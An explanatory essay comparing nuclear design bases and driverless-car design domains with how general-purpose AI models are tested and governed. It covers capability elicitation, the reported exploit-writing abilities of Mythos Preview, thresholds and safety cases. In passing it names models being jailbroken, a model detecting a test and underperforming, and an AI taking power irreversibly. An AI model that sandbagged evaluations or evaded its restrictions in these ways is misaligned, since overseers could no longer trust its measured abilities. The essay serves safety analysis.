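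*Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, gives the example of the backup pumps that feed water to a reactor's steam generators. Their function is to carry heat away from the core when the main water supply fails. The design basis sets a minimum flow, how many seconds the pumps have to deliver it, the highest pressure they must pump against and how many hours the system must work without AC power. It also covers the earthquakes and tornadoes the system must survive.

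A *design-basis accident* is a hypothetical accident that a nuclear plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Design-basis accident*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* lists examples, such as a break in the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel. A *beyond-design-basis* event is also possible, but engineers judged it too unlikely to design for fully. Analysts still study such events to learn how much the design can withstand, according to the NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents*.

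These definitions make the analysis finite. Engineers can't examine every wave that might reach a plant, but a wall that holds back the highest credible wave will also hold back lower ones. The analysis is complete once they have shown that each function survives its worst case.

An inspector can compare a plant with the limits stated in its design basis. A containment building that cannot hold its design pressure is outside its design basis, because holding that pressure is part of its function. Feedwater piping that cannot withstand the pressure required by the engineering code is defective, but the feedwater system stays within its design basis unless the piping is so degraded that the system cannot remove enough heat.

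In a draft guide, *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*, NRC staff acknowledged that they had applied the definition of design bases inconsistently. Their inspections in the mid-1980s had also found that some operators were not maintaining their design bases adequately.

### A wrong number at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had estimated the highest likely tsunami several times.

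| Date | Height above sea level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s, original design | 3.1 m | The tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake, as measured at a nearby port |
| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The same method with newer sea-floor and tide data |
| 2007–2009, trial calculation | About 15 m | A magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima |
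| 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m | Marks that the water left on buildings |

The 2002 figures come from a timeline in NEI Magazine, and the last row comes from TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level, so the water stood 4 to 5 metres deep around the main buildings. It disabled the emergency power supply, the seawater cooling and nearly all the battery power for instruments. This common cause defeated three levels of protection together, and three reactors suffered severe damage.

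The design basis was badly wrong, but investigators could identify the error. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that the original designers had relied on local records, which contained no large tsunami from a nearby source. The US regulation *10 CFR 50 App A* requires designers to add a margin to the worst recorded event because records are short and inaccurate. TEPCO had no guideline for tsunamis and used the worst recorded event without a margin. The later method, from 2002, included the assumption that no earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench off the plant would cause a tsunami.

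Investigators also found that TEPCO took no precautions after its trial calculation, which was almost exactly right. The company asked the civil engineers to review the method, and the regulator did not demand any precautions in the meantime.

The earthquake also shook the first five reactors harder than their designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had notably damaged safety equipment. The designers had left generous margins for shaking and much smaller ones for flooding. Because the two hazards had separate limits, investigators could tell which protection had been inadequate. Farther up the coast, the tsunami reached 13 metres at the Onagawa plant, which had a design basis of 13.6 metres, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix E*. An adequate design basis was therefore possible on that coast, so Fukushima is poor evidence against using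 design bases at all.

### Where a driverless car may drive

A driverless car contains learned systems, but it has one job. Its developer can therefore state an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the car is meant to operate, such as types of road, areas, speeds and weather. This domain serves part of the purpose of a reactor's design basis, although its conditions are usually less exact than a wave height.

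ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, for example when a car's software misinterprets a row of cones. It sorts driving scenarios into four classes.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A lane closure that the car handled correctly in tests | A layout of cones that the car tends to drive through |
| Unknown | An untested layout that it would handle | An untested layout that it would drive through |

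Developers use simulation and road tests to find unknown hazardous scenarios. They then change the car or restrict its domain until the known hazards are acceptably small. They can never list the unknown ones, so they also need evidence that few remain.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The department called the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". It had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps.

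In the terms of ISO 21448, freeway closures had been a known hazardous scenario for six months. Waymo's corrections had not made them safe, so the department removed freeways from the permitted domain until the company could show that a correction worked. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but kept driving on city streets. It had introduced freeway driving in only five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) and could withdraw it without closing the service.

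Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company also said that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But an average over all those miles can hide a dangerous scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closures make up 0.1% of the miles. In closures the cars injure people at 50 times the human rate, and elsewhere at 13% of it. Their overall rate, as a share of the human rate, is

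0.999 × 0.13 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.18

which is also 82% lower. The company would have a true and impressive statistic, and the road workers would still have good reason to want the cars off the freeway.

However, defining a domain does not ensure that a car stays inside it. A closure can appear overnight on a road where the car is allowed to drive. The car has to recognise the closure in time to stay out if closures are outside its domain, or drive through or around it safely if they are inside, and the cars on Route 101 did neither.

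### Why a general-purpose model has neither

A general-purpose model's training objective scores the model's output but does not state a function, so it cannot serve as a design basis, even though it is exact and the developer chose it. A backup pump that delivers too little water has failed at a task named in its design basis. But when a model gives the wrong dose of a drug, the training score does not show whether recommending doses was ever one of its functions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the related point that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

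The uses of the model are also open-ended. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the safety engineering of a system such as an autopilot into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. These five steps all depend on knowing the application. The next two, specifying how the system works and verifying it, are difficult for any learned system. The last step is to assemble the argument that the system is safe.

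Bloomfield and Rushby report that failed verification has caused no accident involving a modern aircraft. They attribute failures to requirements that did not address the hazards, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not addressed the risk of a fault in a single sensor. If they are right, a general-purpose model lacks a basis for the step where aviation failures originate. They conclude that the developers of each application must carry out the first five steps. Similarly, aviation regulators certify software only as part of a particular aircraft.

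Users choose the setting in which a general-purpose model operates. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, but a model's developer may not know that a customer has connected the model to a payment system or a hospital's records. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies retrain and reuse these models across sectors, which makes it harder to distinguish users from producers. There is no standard way to list which systems depend on which model, or who is responsible where they connect.

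Even a developer who knew every setting would have trouble naming the worst case. Engineers can rank tsunamis by height, so a structure that can survive a 15-metre tsunami can also survive a 10-metre one. Prompts cannot be ranked this way. A model may refuse an openly dangerous request but mishandle a harmless one with unusual wording, and a model that passes a test with a very long document may still fail with a short one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adapting worst-case events to AI but doubt that anyone could easily list enough of them.

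Developers set capability thresholds for a few extreme dangers, such as help with making weapons, but these thresholds do not define a boundary for ordinary use. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 do not explain the choice of worst cases. They would also examine representative uses in detail, because a small harm may become intolerable when a model repeats it at vast scale.

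### Khlaaf's proposal

Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, proposed extending operational design domains from cars to AI in general. She argues that assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task is intractable and the wrong place to start. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. An AI model would likewise need a separate assessment for each intended use.

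The assessor describes that use under five headings.

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application | Health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data trained the model, human reviewers |
| Vector, the route by which a problem arises or spreads | Training data, a sensor, a programming interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race |
| Assets | Data, money, computing equipment |

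The assessor then looks for hazards that arise when these interact. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not represent some groups properly. The application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the classifier may miss a cancer when someone uses it on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates this "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. The assessor recommends changes, rates the hazard again and repeats this until no undesirable risk remains.

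For a product with a definite purpose, this is a sensible procedure. It could have found the classifier's problem before a patient did, and it would suit the kitchen-equipment firm's payment agent. But it produces many combinations. Khlaaf's sample list has 16 kinds of user or agent, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which gives

16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 36,176

combinations for a single application, before anyone divides the application into tasks. Most will be irrelevant, and an experienced assessor would pass over them quickly. A company whose product has one use could manage this, but a model developer with thousands of customers could not do it for all of them.

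The headings also organise the search without setting limits. An assessor who has filled them in knows that the classifier is for health care and that race matters, but has no equivalent of the 3.1 metres that investigators could compare with the height of the water at Fukushima. Someone would have to add such limits, such as the range of skin tones, cameras and lighting for which the developer has shown that the classifier works. Khlaaf's scheme has room for them, since she encourages companies to add finer categories. She leaves the likelihood of each hazard to future research, so the frequency ratings still depend on judgement.

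The proposal requires someone to choose a use for the model first. The company selling the product can then restrict it to that use, as a medical service does when it blocks questions unrelated to medicine. The underlying model would still have no domain, and Khlaaf does not claim otherwise. A company that sells access to the model for any purpose has no such restriction to enforce.

### Byrnes's objection

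Some AI researchers think this limitation will become permanent as AI improves. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes this argument in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do what a very capable person can. Byrnes was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged the field to adopt ordinary engineering practice and write hundreds of pages of specifications, with tolerances for error in each area of use.

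Byrnes used to work at an engineering company that built equipment such as a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The staff knew what each part had to do. A sensor, for example, had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with limited noise and drift, within a stated range of conditions. They could not test the exact device in those surroundings beforehand, but it worked the first time. They had trusted it because they understood how it worked and had checked that understanding against many measurements from other tests.

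Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994, when Bezos started Amazon, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Such an AI would be worth billions because it would do useful things that no one had thought of, so a complete specification would remove most of the reason for building it.

He still thinks engineers need at least high-reliability methods, because an AI of this kind could take power irreversibly and so has to behave well the first time it gets the chance. He expects a useful specification to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its individual actions, but says he does not know how to write or test one.

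The argument is persuasive for an AI with complete freedom to run a company. It is weaker for most present uses, because the owner of the kitchen-equipment firm wants the payment agent to pay invoices and would be alarmed if it started a new line of business. Companies can often get much of the value of a general-purpose model from a product with a narrow function. Byrnes would reply that the economic incentive to remove the restrictions is enormous, which seems right, but this is a prediction about what companies will choose.

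### Specifying only what must not happen

A commenter on Byrnes's essay, drawing on Leveson's STAMP, replies that engineers need to specify only the outcomes they want to prevent and the states in which those outcomes become possible, not everything a system does. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, engineers can treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to avoid, whatever the device is for.

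Byrnes anticipates this reply and answers it with a dilemma. A clever AI that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes. If the AI obeys the spirit instead, the list could be as short as "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to make an AI that reliably obeys the spirit of a rule.

His dilemma assumes that the AI itself has to obey the rules. In the payment example, separate software enforces them, so a literal rule is enough if it covers the only route to the bank and the software can use the ledger to check compliance. The reply therefore works where people can control the route to harm and measure the dangerous state.

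A list of unacceptable outcomes does much less for the imagined company founder. A program can check a payment against an order, but not whether an advertisement misleads customers or a contract cheats a supplier. New activities also create new hazards. Someone writing such a list for an online bookshop in 1994 would probably not have included a data-centre fault that takes thousands of other companies offline. Whenever the AI changed the business, people would have to understand the change in time to revise the list.

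A list of prohibited outcomes is only part of a design basis. The designers at Fukushima knew they had to keep the reactors cool, but they misjudged the conditions in which the cooling had to work.

### Specifications that developers already write

Another commenter points out that AI companies already write very long specifications for their models. These cover what a model should do when someone asks for a biological weapon, wants medical advice or asks whether it is conscious, and the specifications get longer as models become more capable. Ziosi and colleagues likewise describe detailed behaviour specifications that guide trainers, data labellers and evaluators.

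This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can specify a general-purpose model's behaviour. A written rule also helps an investigator. If a specification prohibits flattery, a flattering answer violates it, and the developer cannot dismiss the answer as a matter of taste.

But it is harder to show that a model meets its behaviour specification than that a physical system meets its design basis. Engineers derive a pump's required flow from an accident analysis, then show that the pump delivers it. Developers use the specification in training, then test whether the model tends to follow it. To show that the model breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 trials with no violations, by the 3/n rule, and the result applies only to the kinds of use they sampled.

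In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes distinguishes *reliability* in familiar conditions from *robustness* when conditions change. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but fail in cold rain. He thinks language models can be very reliable at a particular task in a particular situation, but notes that years of work have not produced one that nobody can trick into ignoring its restrictions (*jailbreak*). A rule against giving weapons instructions may be clear even if nobody has defined the range of prompts under which it must hold.

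A third commenter would settle for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Car makers do not solve every problem that traffic causes, but better brakes still save lives. Byrnes accepts that this is better than nothing. It is considerably more useful for an agent whose tools and inputs stay within the tested range, and product developers could state that range as the beginning of a real design basis.

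### Borrowed words

Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argue that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline, which they call "safety revisionism". In engineering, safety means keeping a system from causing intolerable harm in a particular setting, including harm it causes while working as intended. In AI, they write, the word often refers to whether a model follows human goals or has dangerous capabilities. They consider it impossible to assess a model's "general" safety without a stated use.

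In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI companies use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting the model. Khlaaf and Myers West think this should be called boundary testing or stress testing. In engineering, however, boundary testing requires a defined limit. A tester can raise the pressure in a vessel to its design limit and somewhat beyond, then stop. A general-purpose model has no such limit, so a red team stops when it runs out of time or ideas.

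Khlaaf and Myers West also ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr recommended that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in daily life. He thought experts should calculate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both, and they make the same complaint about how those companies use safety cases. Their main concern is military AI, where a general test score may help justify using a model for intelligence or targeting.

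They reject average human performance as a standard for such systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The Waymo case gives this some support, since a comparison with human drivers would not reveal a tendency to enter construction sites. It would still be wrong to ignore the comparison if it shows that far fewer people are injured. A regulator can take the avoided injuries into account and still prohibit driving on freeways.

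Their criticism of the vocabulary is largely justified, because a reader who knows the word "safety" from aviation will assume that someone has defined the aircraft, the conditions and the tolerable risk. They are less clear about what a model's developer should do before any product exists. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and a flaw in it may reach every product built on it. Bloomfield and Rushby start more practically, by asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to people who build applications. Aircraft makers expect good metal from their suppliers, although good metal alone does not get an aircraft certified as safe. A model developer could similarly state which languages, input lengths and tools it has tested and the failure rates it found, and leave judging the product's safety to someone who knows its purpose.

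## Capabilities found after release, and the thresholds and safety cases meant to cover them

A year after testing, a model may be able to do considerably more than its test results showed, for example because users have found better ways to prompt it. Physical equipment rarely behaves like this. A backup pump's capacity does not grow as its operators gain experience with it. Developers of the most advanced models have no design basis to work from, so they use capability thresholds and safety cases to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Both have to allow for abilities that nobody has found yet.

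### How the same weights come to do more

Training determines how a model responds to every possible prompt, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of those prompts. Anyone who finds a better prompt than the testers did gets better answers without changing the weights.

The best-known example of a capability found after release came from adding one phrase to a prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave an OpenAI model arithmetic word problems. On MultiArith, a set of problems that need several steps, the model got 17.7% right, and 78.7% when they put "Let's think step by step" before the answer. On GSM8K, a harder set, the phrase raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. An older GPT-3 model that other researchers had trained specially for GSM8K had reached 33%.

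The phrase probably works because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use the intermediate sums. The phrase made little difference on problems that need only one step and did not help with common-sense questions, so a tester who tried it only on those would have missed the effect. Kojima and colleagues, who worked at the University of Tokyo and Google, used the model through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface, so they found this ability as users of a product that was already on sale.

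Besides changing the prompt, people can draw new capabilities out of a released model by connecting it to tools or building a *scaffold*, a program that organises the model's steps and passes results between them. They can also have the model write many answers and pick the best, or *fine-tune* it, which means giving it a short extra round of training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it costs so little that it belongs with the other methods.

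To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted each one into extra training. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and someone then improves it. If an unimproved model would have needed C′ to score as well, the *compute-equivalent gain* is

C′ / C

One case is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

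| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

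Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, though they ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also narrower than those from more training. A calculator, for example, helps mainly with arithmetic. The costs may matter more than the gains, because a great many organisations can afford to improve a leading model that very few could train. Some of the fine-tuning cost less than 0.01% of the original training, which would be under $5,000 for GPT-4, based on an estimated training cost of $50 million.

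### What a larger allowance reveals

Newer models can work on a task for hours, so test results now depend heavily on how long a tester lets them continue. Testers usually set the limit in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was correct.

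| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

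The gains in software are small partly because testers already use generous limits there. HealthBench is different, because a limit hundreds of times higher produced almost no gain. FrontierMath's figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

The scoring also somewhat overstates the models' performance. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This scoring is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but much less so for a patient who wants advice. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25.2 points when the models found out whether they were right and 9.3 when they did not.

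The effect on hacking tasks is larger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen and several of the co-authors work, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed limit may understate ability by more each year.

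Scaffolds can also have a large effect on scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares scaffolds on a test for AI assistants, keeping the model and tasks the same. Claude Opus scored 56% with the worst scaffold and 84% with the best. Two leading models from other companies did not benefit in the same way, so testers cannot apply one standard correction to every score.

### Claude Mythos Preview

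Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The company's security researchers had discovered that it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write programs that exploited them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model, in effect, to find a security flaw. One of the flaws it found was 27 years old and could crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

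A month earlier, the same researchers had written that Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Nobody had trained it specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

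The testers learned little from their standard tests, because Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of them. They turned to real software, where they could also look for previously unknown flaws, which the model could not have memorised.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model for defensive work only. The company's thresholds did not prompt this caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains in a footnote that the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, did not require the restriction. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Carlini and colleagues describe their findings as coming from the month before the announcement, so the company was probably already using the model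 when it learned how well the model could hack.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The disagreement arose partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because some tests were too easy to separate the two models.

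This index mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find them. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

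AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview show how quickly a test result can go out of date. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. It completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

Anthropic was still measuring Mythos Preview's capabilities two months after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the company found the model could turn a newly published flaw into a working attack in hours, instead of the weeks this had previously taken. The April report had already described the ability, but the speed matters to anyone who needs a week to install a patch.

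### What a capability threshold has to contain

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for models that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" threshold, which covers help with new kinds of weapon, it also needs safeguards during development.

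A threshold works only if a test can show whether a model has reached it. The test has to be hard enough, and the testers have to try as hard as an attacker would. Both requirements are hard to meet. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its security suites, which take a person up to 12 hours, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The suite could therefore show that the models were very capable, but it couldn't measure the limits of their ability.

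The developer also needs a margin for ability that the test missed. Davidson and colleagues call this a *safety buffer* and suggest applying safeguards at a level below the one considered dangerous. AISI's figures show how large it might have to be. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete eight-hour hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens, the model manages two-hour tasks and seems to be safely below the threshold by a factor of four. With 50 million it manages 14-hour tasks and is well past it. If the developer expects determined users to multiply the measured horizon by g, it should act once

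measured horizon × g ≥ 8 hours

With g = 7, as in AISI's results, the developer should act when the model reaches about 1.1 hours in the cheaper test. But a generous margin has a drawback, because safeguards against hacking also hinder people repairing software. The developer also has to guess g for scaffolds nobody has built yet.

Frameworks deal with this margin unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 25% for how it allows for later improvements. That developer sensibly equips the model with tools and scaffolding that an attacker might use, but it chooses them from those currently available. It mentions that automated AI research might produce better ones but doesn't explain how it allows for them.

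Finally, developers need a rule for when to test again. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for a new test whenever the effective compute used in training more than doubled or someone made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company must publish a new discussion of the risks when it releases a "significantly more capable" model. These triggers suit new models better than old ones that become more dangerous because someone publishes a better scaffold or tokens get cheaper. If the price of a token halved every six months, an attacker who can afford 2.5 million tokens today could afford 50 million in a little over two years, without anyone training a new model. A developer could add triggers for both cases, such as a fixed fall in token price or a large jump in any public test score.

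### What the frameworks and laws require

The research organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) that 12 companies had published such policies. Nine of these included capability thresholds, and nine covered when or how often to test. Only seven included a commitment to draw out the model's full abilities during testing.

| Document | What it requires on thresholds |
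|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, drawn from the main foreseeable routes to severe harm |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached |
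| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk |

The EU code's requirement to include a tier the model has not yet reached is useful because a developer could otherwise keep a scale its model had already passed, which would give no further warning. But developers choose the levels themselves under both the EU measure and the Californian clause. Many levels are also defined in words rather than numbers, and "meaningful uplift" to a weapon maker leaves more room for argument than a wave height in metres. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while methods are still changing, whereas xAI and Magic rely heavily on test scores.

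*Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the third version of Anthropic's policy, describes less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall assessments of risk. One remaining threshold is whether AI compresses two years of progress in AI research into one. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross it, but was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. A company might prefer overall assessments because they can express such doubt better than a yes or no, but they also make it harder for outsiders to show that the company broke its own rule.

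### Arguing from inability

A safety case can combine the tests, margins and safeguards in one argument. British nuclear regulators adopted the approach in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goal and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to show how it meets that goal.

The simplest safety case for a general-purpose model is that it cannot do the harmful thing. For an attack on computer networks, the argument might run like this:

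1. To add seriously to the danger, the model would have to write working exploits for flaws that are not yet public.
2. Testers gave it tools, time and help at least as good as an attacker is likely to have.
3. It did not produce a working exploit.
4. Releasing it will therefore add little to the danger.

If the model writes one working exploit, that disproves the claim that it can't. A new scaffold or cheaper tokens can invalidate the claim about the testers' effort even if nobody has yet produced an exploit. The argument also fails if the model can help attackers in some other way, such as by turning published flaws into attacks before people install the fixes. If the model detected the test and underperformed in response, the testers' failures are very weak evidence that it can't write an exploit.

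A low success rate is not the same as inability. Anthropic described Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits by itself as near 0%. If "several hundred" Firefox attempts means 300, two successes are a rate of about 0.7%. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would expect about seven working exploits, and the chance of getting none would be

(1 − 2/300)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

The attempts were probably not independent, because some flaws are easier to exploit than others, but the attacker would look for the easy ones. Repeated attempts are also affordable, since a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

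An inability argument is much stronger when extra tokens stop improving a model's performance. On AISI's simulated company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before it ran out of tokens, so a larger allowance would probably not have helped. Most other models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit. McFadyen and colleagues point out that even a plateau may reflect the way the test was set up, so a developer should try several scaffolds before relying on it.

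Once a model can cause the harm in question, the developer's safety case has to rest on safeguards rather than on the model's inability. In June 2026 Anthropic released a later model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. A safety case for Fable 5 depends on whether anyone can get around its safeguards, which can't be determined by testing what the underlying model is able to do.

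### Safety built in before the test

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without most of what makes it useful. In established industries, engineers start the case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs for release, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they base their case on years of design decisions that made a crash less likely.

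AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this record doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out the methods those industries used.

The paper's alternative starts with a list of hazards. Developers first try to remove each one, then reduce what they cannot remove, then record who accepts the remaining risk. To keep a model from helping make biological weapons, for instance, developers would consider what to leave out of the training data, then train the model to refuse such requests, then add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. The paper sets out an example argument with evidence from development, release and later use.

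This criticism seems right about misuse of specific knowledge, where a developer can trace the danger to something in the data. It applies less well to Mythos Preview. If the model's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, Anthropic could not have designed it out without making the model worse at the work customers wanted. Starting the safety case during training would still have had some value, because the case would have had to address internal use and so might have required the security tests before staff started using the model widely.

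Feakins and colleagues also have difficulty assessing extreme risks. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The severity of the end of humanity would appear to be infinite, they write, so even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. They turn to a British legal principle that requires the owner of a risk to keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite effort is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the principle gives no stopping point, and someone still has to decide what probability is tolerable.

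Habli also helped to develop a broader structure at the University of York. In Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against values such as fairness and privacy. An integrated one connects the technical evidence to the people and organisation using the system, and a grounded one starts from hazards, as older safety cases do. The overall case has up to four parts:

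- an ethical argument about who bears the risks and who accepted the trade-offs
- a safety argument for the whole system, including its other safeguards and human oversight
- an argument for any model trained for one purpose, such as spotting pedestrians
- an argument for any general-purpose model, based on tests of its dangerous abilities and on its safeguards

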